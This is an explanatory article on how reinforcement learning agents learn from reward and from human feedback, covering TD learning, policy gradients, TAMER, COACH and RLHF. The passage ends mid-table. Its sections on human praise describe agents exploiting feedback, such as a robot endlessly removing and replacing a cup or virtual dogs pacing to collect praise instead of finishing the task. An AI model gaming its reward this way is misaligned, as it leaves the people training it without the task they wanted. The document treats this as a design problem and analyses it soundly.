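# Learning from reward, from human teaching and from human text: how reinforcement learning agents learn, and where language models fit

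## How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems which learn by acting. Such a system tries something, observes what follows, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour so that the number tends to be higher in future. The name comes from experimental psychology, where reinforcement means an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it just did. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed much of the modern theory, for which they won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sutton is now a prominent sceptic about language models. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play board games, control robots and, more recently, train large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

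An agent can also learn from people, who can approve or disapprove of what it does, tell it what to do, show it how, or pick the better of two attempts. Language models start by learning from text that people have written for one another. These kinds of teaching provide different information, and the differences are easiest to see by comparing each kind with learning from reward alone.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

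An agent is a system that observes its environment and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives observations from, including people. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the environment's state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and observes the new state $S_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats.

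In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors are therefore part of its environment, and so is the machinery that computes its reward, even if that machinery is inside the robot's body. By this definition, the agent cannot tamper with its reward in the mathematics, but engineers have to prevent tampering in practice.

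The usual formal description of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor $\gamma$ (explained below) and a function

$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Sutton and Barto treat that as a demand on the state, which has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A photograph of a ball in flight fails the test, because it leaves out which way the ball is moving. A photograph together with the ball's velocity passes.

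The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training aims to increase the return, the sum of rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives on the tenth step is multiplied by about 0.39. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. For tasks that do end, such as a game, $\gamma$ can be 1.

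The designer has to choose the reward. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. For a maze, it is often −1 per step until the agent escapes, which favours quick escapes. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the result they want, not the steps they think lead to it, because a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and still lose the game.

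### Value and advantage

Under rewards like these, most moves bring no immediate reward at all, so the agent needs a way to judge a move long before the outcome is known. The value function does this. It is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows its current policy from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The action value is the same expectation with the first action fixed:

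$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\,]$$

The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state. Suppose stepping right from some cell leads to an expected return of 0.9 and stepping left to 0.5, and the policy picks each half the time. The value of the cell is then 0.7, and the two advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. These advantages depend on the current policy. If the policy changes so that it always steps right from that cell, the value becomes 0.9 and the advantage of stepping right drops to zero, even though stepping right still leads to an expected return of 0.9.

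### The temporal-difference error

The most obvious way to learn a value function is to play many episodes to the end, record the return that followed each state, and average the returns for each state. These are called Monte Carlo methods. They work, but the agent can't update its value estimates until an episode ends.

Temporal-difference learning updates after every step. It rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a state must equal the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When the current estimates break this condition, the size of the gap is the temporal-difference error,

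$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

and the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards closing it:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, a number between 0 and 1.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home. A driver leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, the driver sees that it is raining and expects the rest of the trip to take 35 minutes. If elapsed time is treated as the reward, with no discounting, the error is 5 + 35 − 30 = +10. The first guess was about ten minutes too low, and the driver can correct it immediately. The later errors are −5 after a quick stretch of motorway, +5 when the driver gets stuck behind a slow truck, and +3 after a further delay behind it. The driver gets home after 43 minutes. The errors add up to 13, the gap between the first prediction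 and the outcome, but each became available as soon as the driver's expectations changed.

Temporal-difference learning updates its estimates using other estimates. For a fixed policy with a table of values, mathematicians have proved that these estimates converge to the right answer, given suitable step sizes. The method can also get more out of the same data. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an observer sees eight short episodes. One starts in state X, moves to state Y with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in Y, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning both put the value of Y at 3/4, because six of the eight visits to Y ended with a reward of 1. Monte Carlo puts the value of X at 0, because the only return seen from X was 0. Temporal-difference learning, run over these episodes until its estimates settle, puts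 it at 3/4, because X led to Y. If the process is Markov, the temporal-difference estimate will do better on new data. As of 2018, temporal-difference methods had usually learned faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks involving chance, but nobody had proved that they do so in general.

### A corridor, twice through

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and moves one cell to the right at each step. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other move gives 0. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and let all value estimates start at 0.

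On the first pass, the moves out of cells 1, 2 and 3 each give an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimates for those cells don't change. The move from cell 4 into cell 5 gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for cell 4 rises to 0.5.

On the second pass, the moves from cells 1 and 2 again produce no error. The move from cell 3 to cell 4 still brings no reward, but cell 4 now has an estimate of 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and the estimate for cell 3 rises to 0.225. The last move has an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the estimate for cell 4 to 0.75.

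| Cell | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Credit for the reward moves back one cell per pass, reaching cell 2 on the third pass and cell 1 on the fourth. In a corridor of a hundred cells, the starting cell's value would stay at zero until the ninety-ninth pass.

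Multi-step methods speed this up by counting several actual rewards before estimating the rest. In a grid world from Sutton and Barto, after the agent reaches the goal once, a one-step method credits only the last action, while a ten-step method credits the last ten. However, the totals from longer stretches of actual rewards also vary more by chance. On a random walk with 19 states, intermediate lengths gave the smallest errors.

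### Changing the policy

So far the agent has only learned to predict. To act better, it can estimate the value of each action and pick the action with the highest value, or it can use a policy-gradient method to adjust the parameters of its policy directly. Policy-gradient methods matter most for what follows because engineers train language models with methods descended from them.

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return from the start of an episode under the policy with parameters $\theta$. The agent should move $\theta$ in the direction that increases $J$. The trouble is that a change of policy also changes which states the agent gets to, and how it does so depends on an environment that the agent does not know. The policy gradient theorem gets round this:

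$$\nabla J(\theta) \propto \sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the share of time that the agent spends in state $s$. No derivative of $\mu$ appears on the right, so the agent can estimate the whole expression simply by acting and recording what happens. Each action then leads to an update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

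where $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. The gradient is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The advantage estimate sets how far to go, and if it is negative the update makes the action less probable. The logarithm comes from dividing by the action's probability. Without that division, an action that the agent chooses often would win merely by getting more updates.

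The classic version, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, used the full return $G_t$ in place of the advantage. Subtracting a baseline from the return can remove a lot of noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The natural baseline is the value of the state, and the return minus this value estimates the advantage. The temporal-difference error can also estimate the advantage. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes it as an unbiased estimate, which holds exactly when the value function is accurate. Methods that train a policy and a value function together in this way are called actor–critic methods.

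Suppose the agent in the corridor can now choose between left and right. It has an adjustable preference $h$ for each action in each cell, and the probability of an action is proportional to $e^h$. All preferences start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The agent happens to walk straight to the goal twice, with the value estimates shown in the table. On the second pass, the error in cell 3 is 0.45. The gradient of $\ln \pi(\text{right})$ is +0.5 with respect to the "right" preference and −0.5 with respect to the "left" one. With a step size of 1, the preferences become +0.225 and −0.225, and the probability of stepping right from cell 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.61. The error in cells 1 and 2 was zero, so the probabilities there stay at 0.5.

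In 1992, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon gave early proof that such small corrections can add up to real skill. Its neural network learned to predict the outcome of positions by playing against itself, with the temporal-difference error as the training signal, and it came to play near the level of the best humans. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero later made reinforcement learning known to a far wider public.

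### Exploration and sparse reward

The corridor agent walked straight to the goal by luck. An agent that has to find reward for itself must explore, which means trying actions whose results it has not yet learned. Each time it explores, it gives up the chance to use the best action it has found so far.

Sutton and Barto measured how much reward an agent loses by not exploring, using 2,000 randomly generated problems. In each problem, the agent chose 1,000 times among ten actions with different average rewards. An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate levelled off at about 1 unit of reward per choice, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of that action were disappointing and it never tried it again. An agent that chose at random a tenth of the time usually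 found the best action, but could pick it no more than 91% of the time because it never stopped making random choices.

Exploration is logically unavoidable because "best" is a relative property, as Barto and Dietterich point out in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory can stop as soon as they see it, but someone looking for the better of two options has to examine both.

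Learning is much harder when reward comes only at the end of a long task. Until the agent first reaches the reward, every error is zero, so it has nothing to learn from. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random (and stays put when it bumps into the left wall) needs 20 steps on average to reach the goal. Over a distance of 100 moves, it needs about 10,000. If every wrong step sends the agent back to the start, as one slip can in a long proof or a delicate assembly job, it needs 30 steps on average for a distance of 4 moves and about two million for a distance of 20. Even after the first success, a one-step method has to carry the credit back one state at a time.

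An agent can learn through millions of failures in a simulator. Barto told Brodsky, in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, that learning in the physical world takes much longer because simulations run so much faster, and that a robot's errors can damage the robot. These limits make human teaching useful in practice. A person who can say "warmer" partway through a task, or demonstrate it once while the agent watches, removes most of the blind search.

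### Evaluative and instructive learning

Learning from reward is evaluative. After acting, the agent finds out how good its action was, but not whether another action would have been better. Instructive learning, which most of the literature calls supervised learning, starts from examples that someone has labeled with the right answer. According to Sutton and Barto, evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action the learner took, while instructive feedback is the same whatever the learner did.

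Barto and Dietterich illustrate learning from reward with a person walking around with a mobile phone, looking for a signal. The signal bars show how strong the signal is where the person is standing, but not where to go next. In a supervised version of the task, someone would give the person a list of the places with the best reception.

Written as updates to a policy, the two look almost alike:

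$$\text{instructive:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla \ln \pi(a^* \mid s, \theta)$$

$$\text{evaluative:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat{A}\,\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$$

In the first, $a^*$ is the teacher's answer. In the second, $a$ is the agent's own choice, and the multiplier $\hat{A}$ can be negative. If there are a thousand possible actions, one instructive example identifies the right one, while one evaluative signal rates only the action the agent took. Instruction is therefore far quicker when there is a competent teacher. But it pulls the learner towards the teacher's answer even when a better one exists, whereas evaluation can lead to actions that no teacher knew.

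The data also differ, because a supervised learner receives examples from a fixed source, while a reinforcement learner's own choices decide which situations it sees. Barto and Dietterich explain that any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement task, usually a harder one, by treating a small prediction error as a large reward. They find no general way to do the reverse. A supervised learner tries to predict well across all its inputs, but a reinforcement learner needs to find the choice with the highest reward. A model that predicts reward badly for almost every choice may still identify the best one.

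### Can a single number express any goal?

To use any of these methods, someone must be able to write the goal as a reward. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, this is always possible, because everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what this requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions and may be uncertain. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

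- Completeness: for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

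These four conditions guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the agent's entire past. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the goal must meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Under this condition, putting the same step in front of two histories may only scale the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor. The goal of visiting a museum exactly once breaks this condition because a first visit turns a second one from desirable to undesirable. Preferences match a reward that depends only on the latest step if and only if they meet all five conditions, and a version of the proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean.

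In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who has a task in mind and wants a reward that conveys it. In one example, the environment has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. No reward based on the current step can make the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, because if the second action is as good as the first in each state separately, it is also as good in both together. But if the designer lets the acceptable policies differ a little in score, giving the second action a slightly lower reward solves the problem. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists and find one if it does.

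A designer can often fix such failures by adding memory to the state, for instance a record of past museum visits. The more serious objection is to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function can only encode goals whose parts are all comparable on one scale. Someone torn between justice and mercy may have no preference between two outcomes without finding them equally good, and a single number can't record that difference. Barto told Brodsky that he considers learning from several reward signals at once "really quite important".

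The objection matters little when success is easy to define, as in backgammon or a maze, but it is serious for a goal like "be helpful to people", because scoring that goal with a single number means settling trade-offs that the people themselves have not settled.

### Six signals to learn from

Reward is the first of six signals an agent can learn from. The other five come from people, and they differ in when the agent receives them and in how much evaluation or instruction they contain.

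| Signal | Who or what produces it | When | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A rule or check in the environment, which a designer usually wrote | After an action, often only at the end of the task | How good the result was, as a number to add up over time (evaluative) |
| Approval or disapproval | A person watching the agent | Moments after the action | Whether what the agent just did was good or bad (evaluative) |
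| Command | A person who wants something done | Before the action | What to do or what state to bring about, often without how (instructive about the goal) |
| Demonstration | A person doing the task | Usually before the agent acts | Which action the person took in each situation (instructive) |
| Comparison | A person looking at two attempts | After both attempts | Which of the two is better, usually without by how much (evaluative) |
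| Text | People writing for other people | Before training begins | Which words followed which in human writing (instructive about the next word) |

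## Approval and disapproval from a human teacher

The easiest way to teach an agent is to watch it and react. The reaction, which can be as simple as a nod, a "no" or a button press, is called evaluative feedback. The teacher doesn't have to program anything or even be able to do the task. Someone who can't fly a helicopter, for example, can still tell a smooth landing from a rough one. But the agent's designer has to decide how a "good" should change the agent's policy, and there is more than one sensible way to do that.

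Suppose a dog wanders into a flowerbed and walks out again, and its owner says "good dog". The praise could be a reward, like a biscuit, in which case the dog should try to collect as much of it as possible. It could be a label that marks walking out as the correct action for a dog in a flowerbed. Or it could mean that walking out was better than what this dog usually does. All three readings lead to much the same behaviour if the learner only ever has one choice to make, such as which of two levers to press, but they lead to different behaviour in a task with several steps.

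### Praise as a reward

Treating the person's signals as rewards requires no new algorithm. They take the place of $R$, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of those signals. However, an agent can earn praise for the same step twice by undoing it in between.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a cupboard and then shut the door. Shutting the door ends the task. The teacher gives +1 for putting the cup in, −0.5 for taking it out again, and +1 for shutting the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are as follows.

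| What the robot does | Return |
|---|---|
| Puts the cup in and shuts the door | 1 + 0.9 = 1.90 |
| Puts the cup in, takes it out, puts it back and shuts the door | 1 − 0.45 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.09 |
| Puts the cup in and takes it out for ever | 2.89 |

The robot gets the most reward by never shutting the door. Researchers call a loop like this a positive reward cycle, because the agent returns to where it started having received more praise than blame. The teacher can break the cycle by making the punishment for taking the cup out more negative than about −0.71, or by praising only the finished job. The designer can break it by making the agent give later praise less weight. With a discount factor below about 0.82, the robot shuts the door straight away.

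Real teachers often create these cycles. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in a garden of nine tiles (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*). The dog had to walk up a path on the left and along the top to a house, without stepping on the four flowerbed tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate moves on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

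The researchers could then add up the feedback along any route. One route goes up the path, turns right, and comes back down through the flowerbeds to the start. Two of its six steps are wrong and four are correct, since leaving a flowerbed counts as correct. The teachers' ratings for this loop added up to +1.20 on average. Of the 39 teachers, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, and 36 gave feedback that made at least one loop rewarding overall, by their own account of what dogs like. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found only one person whose pattern of feedback would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

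Ho and colleagues ran three more experiments, with 180 people in each, to test whether teachers adjust when they see a learner exploiting their feedback. This time the learners responded to the feedback. Some of the learning algorithms maximised the sum of the feedback, and others treated it as evidence about what the teacher wanted. All of them learned to stay on the path. But the reward-maximisers often walked back and forth collecting praise and failed to go into the house, while the others learned the whole task. The teachers did not reduce their praise to stop the back-and-forth walking. The results were similar when the learner on the screen was a four-year-old boy. The task itself was not the obstacle, because every algorithm could learn it from simulated teachers who saved their praise for arrival at the house.

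*Punishment*, a related study of how people punish one another, found that people expect a punishment that sends a message but leaves the recipient no worse off to work as well as one that leaves them worse off. This fits the idea that praise and blame are mainly ways of communicating.

An agent can still learn when its algorithm treats human feedback as ordinary reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach such an agent, a simulated robot called Sophie, to bake a cake, and 17 of them succeeded. Sophie's discount factor of 0.75 may have helped, because it was low enough to remove the loop in the cupboard example.

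### TAMER: predicting what the person will approve of

If a low discount factor helps, a designer can set it to zero. The agent then takes whichever action it expects the person to approve of most, without considering later approval. This treats the person's feedback as a label on the action. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced the best-known version, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement).

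The agent can ignore the future because the teacher has already taken it into account. Someone who approves of a chess move has thought about where it leads, so the agent does not need to work that out again from later approvals. The teacher's feedback also arrives within moments of the action, which removes most of the difficulty of sparse reward.

A TAMER agent keeps a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of the feedback the person would give for action $a$ in state $s$. At each step it does the following:

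1. If the person has given a signal $h$ since the last step, it compares $h$ with the model's prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
2. If there was no signal, it leaves the model alone, because the person may have looked away or may simply be satisfied.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

Step 1 is supervised learning, with the person's signals as the labels. The agent never explores on purpose, but Knox and Stone found that it explored enough. Each time the trainer scolds an action, the agent's prediction for that action drops, and eventually another action has the highest prediction. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

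People also react late. In a fast task, the agent may have acted several times between the action the person meant and the press of the button. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent steps, giving step $i$ a share $c_i$ equal to the probability that the person was reacting to it:

$$\text{error} = h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat H(s_i,a_i)$$

In one test task, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed the teacher's reactions took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

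That task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Agents trained by 19 people beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tuned to learn quickly. For the first five episodes, they also beat a version tuned for better long-run performance, and after that the two performed about equally well. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

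In the puzzle game Tetris, nine people trained agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best comparable method that learned without a teacher needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. However, after thousands of games, methods that searched directly for a good policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make their agents any better, so the trainers' own understanding of Tetris limited how well the agents played.

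### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

The original TAMER used a simple linear model and relied on the designer to describe each situation with a few useful numbers. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with a deep neural network that works from the pixels of a video game. Two successive screens contain 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn from with a few minutes of feedback. So before any person was involved, the researchers trained part of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from those numbers. Only the small remaining part had to learn from people. The agent also stored every signal and learned from each one many times.

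In a test on the Atari game Bowling, nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. A trainer typically gave on the order of 1,000 signals in that time. After seven minutes the agents' average score passed the trainers' average, and by the end it had passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers.

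Deep reinforcement learning methods of the time learned nothing useful about this game in the same 15 minutes, and even with days of training, several scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270. The original TAMER, given the same pixels and the same amount of human training, also failed. In 2020, DeepMind's deep reinforcement learning agent Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark, including Bowling, though it needed billions of frames of play.

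Bowling suits this kind of teaching unusually well because there are only four actions and a trainer sees the result of a throw within seconds. Judging a throw is also easier than making one, which is how an agent can become better than its trainer. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before giving feedback, two to four seconds after the action that counted. The agents learned better when Warnell and colleagues spread the credit evenly over the last four seconds than when they concentrated it on the last second or so. A designer therefore needs to know what trainers wait for before they respond.

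### The same step, praised or scolded

TAMER assumes that the person has a fixed opinion of each action in each situation. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

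The participants did not know that the researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. For two rounds it behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50. People mostly praised the formerly bad dog and scolded the other two, whereas the three groups should have given similar feedback if people had a fixed opinion of that step. Feedback for the bad dog differed significantly from feedback for each of the others, but the difference between the alright dog and the good dog was not statistically significant.

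This looks like the comment reading, and MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback estimates the advantage, or how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. To see how well that fits, suppose that walking through the green squares is worth 0.2, the detour 0.6 and the shortest permitted route 1.0. (These three numbers are only an illustration.)

| What the dog usually did | Value of its usual behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
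|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walked through green ("bad") | 0.2 | +0.4 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour ("alright") | 0.6 | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest route ("good") | 1.0 | −0.4 | −10.8 | −18 |

The advantage matches the sign of people's feedback for the bad dog and the good dog, but not for the alright dog. The alright dog did what it always did, so its advantage was zero, yet people scolded it. Perhaps they lost patience with a repeated fault, or perhaps they were comparing its behavior with the behavior they wanted. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current policy, but it supports the advantage only as a rough approximation of that feedback.

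### COACH: the person as critic

If feedback does estimate the advantage, the agent can use it directly. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, takes the policy-gradient update and puts the person's signal $f$ where the estimated advantage would go:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\,\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s,\theta)$$

Praise makes the action more probable, blame makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing. The agent needs no value function, because the person's feedback takes its place. If the person's signals equal the advantage on average, the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change can improve. This guarantee applies to an idealised teacher, since a real one can't see the policy and has to guess it from the agent's behaviour.

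Interpreting feedback as advantage also explains why a teacher would praise less over time, since the advantage of the right action shrinks to zero as the agent learns to choose it every time. A COACH agent keeps its learned behavior when praise stops, but a TAMER agent can start choosing worse actions even when praise only weakens, because it treats each signal as a measurement of how good the action is.

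MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. Under TAMER, the trainer first used many rapid presses to reward the robot for staying, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. Suppose the model had predicted 10 for staying and 5 for driving. A single +1 is far below 10, so it lowers the prediction for staying, and if that prediction falls below 5, the robot moves. Under COACH, any positive signal makes staying more likely.

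The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and its trainer gave it +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH matched each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and to a fading trace of its earlier actions. For +1 and −1, the trace lost half its strength in just under half a second. For +4, this took almost four minutes, longer than any of the training sessions, so pressing +4 in effect praised everything the robot had done so far.

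That let the trainer use a technique from animal training. The robot learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn this one or to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

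One of the researchers trained the robot in all these trials, using tactics that COACH was designed to benefit from. The researchers had also built the robot's visual features by hand to pick out the ball and the cylinder. The trials show that the method works on a real robot with an expert teacher, but not how well it would work for a first-time user.

### What untrained teachers do

Ordinary people taper their praise, but more slowly than COACH's theory implies, and they don't stop. Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a virtual dog that, unknown to them, followed a script and performed the task perfectly from the fifth day on. Praise for the steps along the path fell steadily, but after seven perfect days it was still around 0.4 on a scale where 1 means a few treats, even though the advantage of those steps was zero by then.

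Fatigue could also explain why feedback dwindles. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe several TAMER studies in which people gave a lot of feedback early on and very little later. In one of them, the agent deliberately performed worse whenever the feedback slowed down, and people responded by giving more. Tired people would be unlikely to do that, so at least part of the decline comes from satisfaction with the agent's behaviour. (The trick had a cost, since the agents ended up performing worse.)

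In Sophie's kitchen, by contrast, people gave more feedback per action as training went on, and many ended up rewarding or punishing nearly every action. According to Thomaz and colleagues, this was because players gradually realised that their feedback was having an effect. Sophie's algorithm showed little immediate response to a signal and then seemed to improve in jumps, so early on players could easily think their feedback was doing nothing.

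The same players also used the reward signal to guide Sophie's next action, although the instructions described it as feedback. A player could attach a signal to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf, before Sophie had done anything with it. They were trying to point out what to pick up next, which is closer to a command than to an evaluation, and the algorithm had no way to process rewards as commands.

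Players also favored positive signals, which made up 69.8% of their feedback on average. Most players already gave mostly positive signals in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing most things wrong. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. An algorithm that treats +1 and −1 as equal and opposite will wrongly count such encouragement as approval of whatever the agent was doing.

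### Silence, faces and the cost of attention

Later researchers have tried to get more information out of each reaction. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that interpret feedback according to the trainer's habits. Some people praise correct actions and say nothing about wrong ones, while others scold mistakes and say nothing about correct actions. By working out which kind of trainer they have, these algorithms can tell whether silence means "right" or "wrong" and learn from it too. They learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number.

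Li and colleagues studied whether an agent could learn from its teacher's facial expressions. They had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Reading expressions reliably in real time was too hard, so the visitors trained the agents with key presses alone. Afterwards the researchers trained a network to predict the key presses from video of the visitors' faces, and in simulation an agent could learn from those predictions alone. Visitors who were told their expressions would count tended to exaggerate them, which made the expressions easier to read.

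In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) sort methods by how a person's signal enters the agent: as part of the reward, as a judgement of an action's value, as a direct change to the policy, or only as an influence on the current decision. They also distinguish evaluative feedback from corrective feedback, in which the teacher tells the agent what it should have done instead.

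Since then, the biggest change has been in the kind of feedback researchers ask for. In RLHF, the method that made human feedback central to training language models, people usually compare two attempts. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers for a framework they revised in 2025. They found comparisons so common that "human feedback" often means only that, and they argue that comparisons greatly limit what people can express. They would like agents to learn from a mixture of ratings, corrections, demonstrations and language, and to account for factors such as how tired the person is.

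People teach in different ways, and no algorithm fully solves this problem. In Ho and colleagues' first dog experiment, 15 of the 39 teachers praised correct moves and scolded wrong ones. Another 16 responded to the kind of tile the dog stepped on, so they praised it for walking along the path even when it was heading away from the house. An agent that took this second group's praise to mean a move was correct would learn to stay on the path but not which way to go.

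Teaching this way also takes a lot of human attention. Deep TAMER's trainers gave about one signal for every 25 steps of the game, which ran at about 20 steps per second. The deep reinforcement learning methods it was compared with trained for 50 to 100 million steps. At 20 steps per second, a person would have to watch for 29 days without a break to see 50 million steps, and would give about two million signals.

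## Commands and descriptions in words

The players who rewarded an empty bowl in Sophie's kitchen were trying to tell the robot what to do next. Words are better for this than a reward button because they can refer to things that haven't happened yet or aren't in the room. An agent has to use commands and descriptions differently. A command specifies what the agent should do or bring about, as in "bring me the red bag". A description states what is good or bad, as in "blue mushrooms are poisonous", and the agent has to work out what to do about it.

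### Two ways to use a command

An agent can feed the command into its policy, so that $\pi(a \mid s)$ becomes $\pi(a \mid s, \text{command})$ and maps the command directly to actions. Alternatively, it can turn the command into a reward function and then work out how to maximise it. For "go to the fruit bowl", the reward function can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in every house even though the right sequence of turns differs.

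*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with commands of the form "go to X" and "move X to Y". One network learned to copy the best possible action for each command. Another learned a reward function from demonstrations.

| How the agent used the command | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
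|---|---|---|---|
| As a choice of action | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
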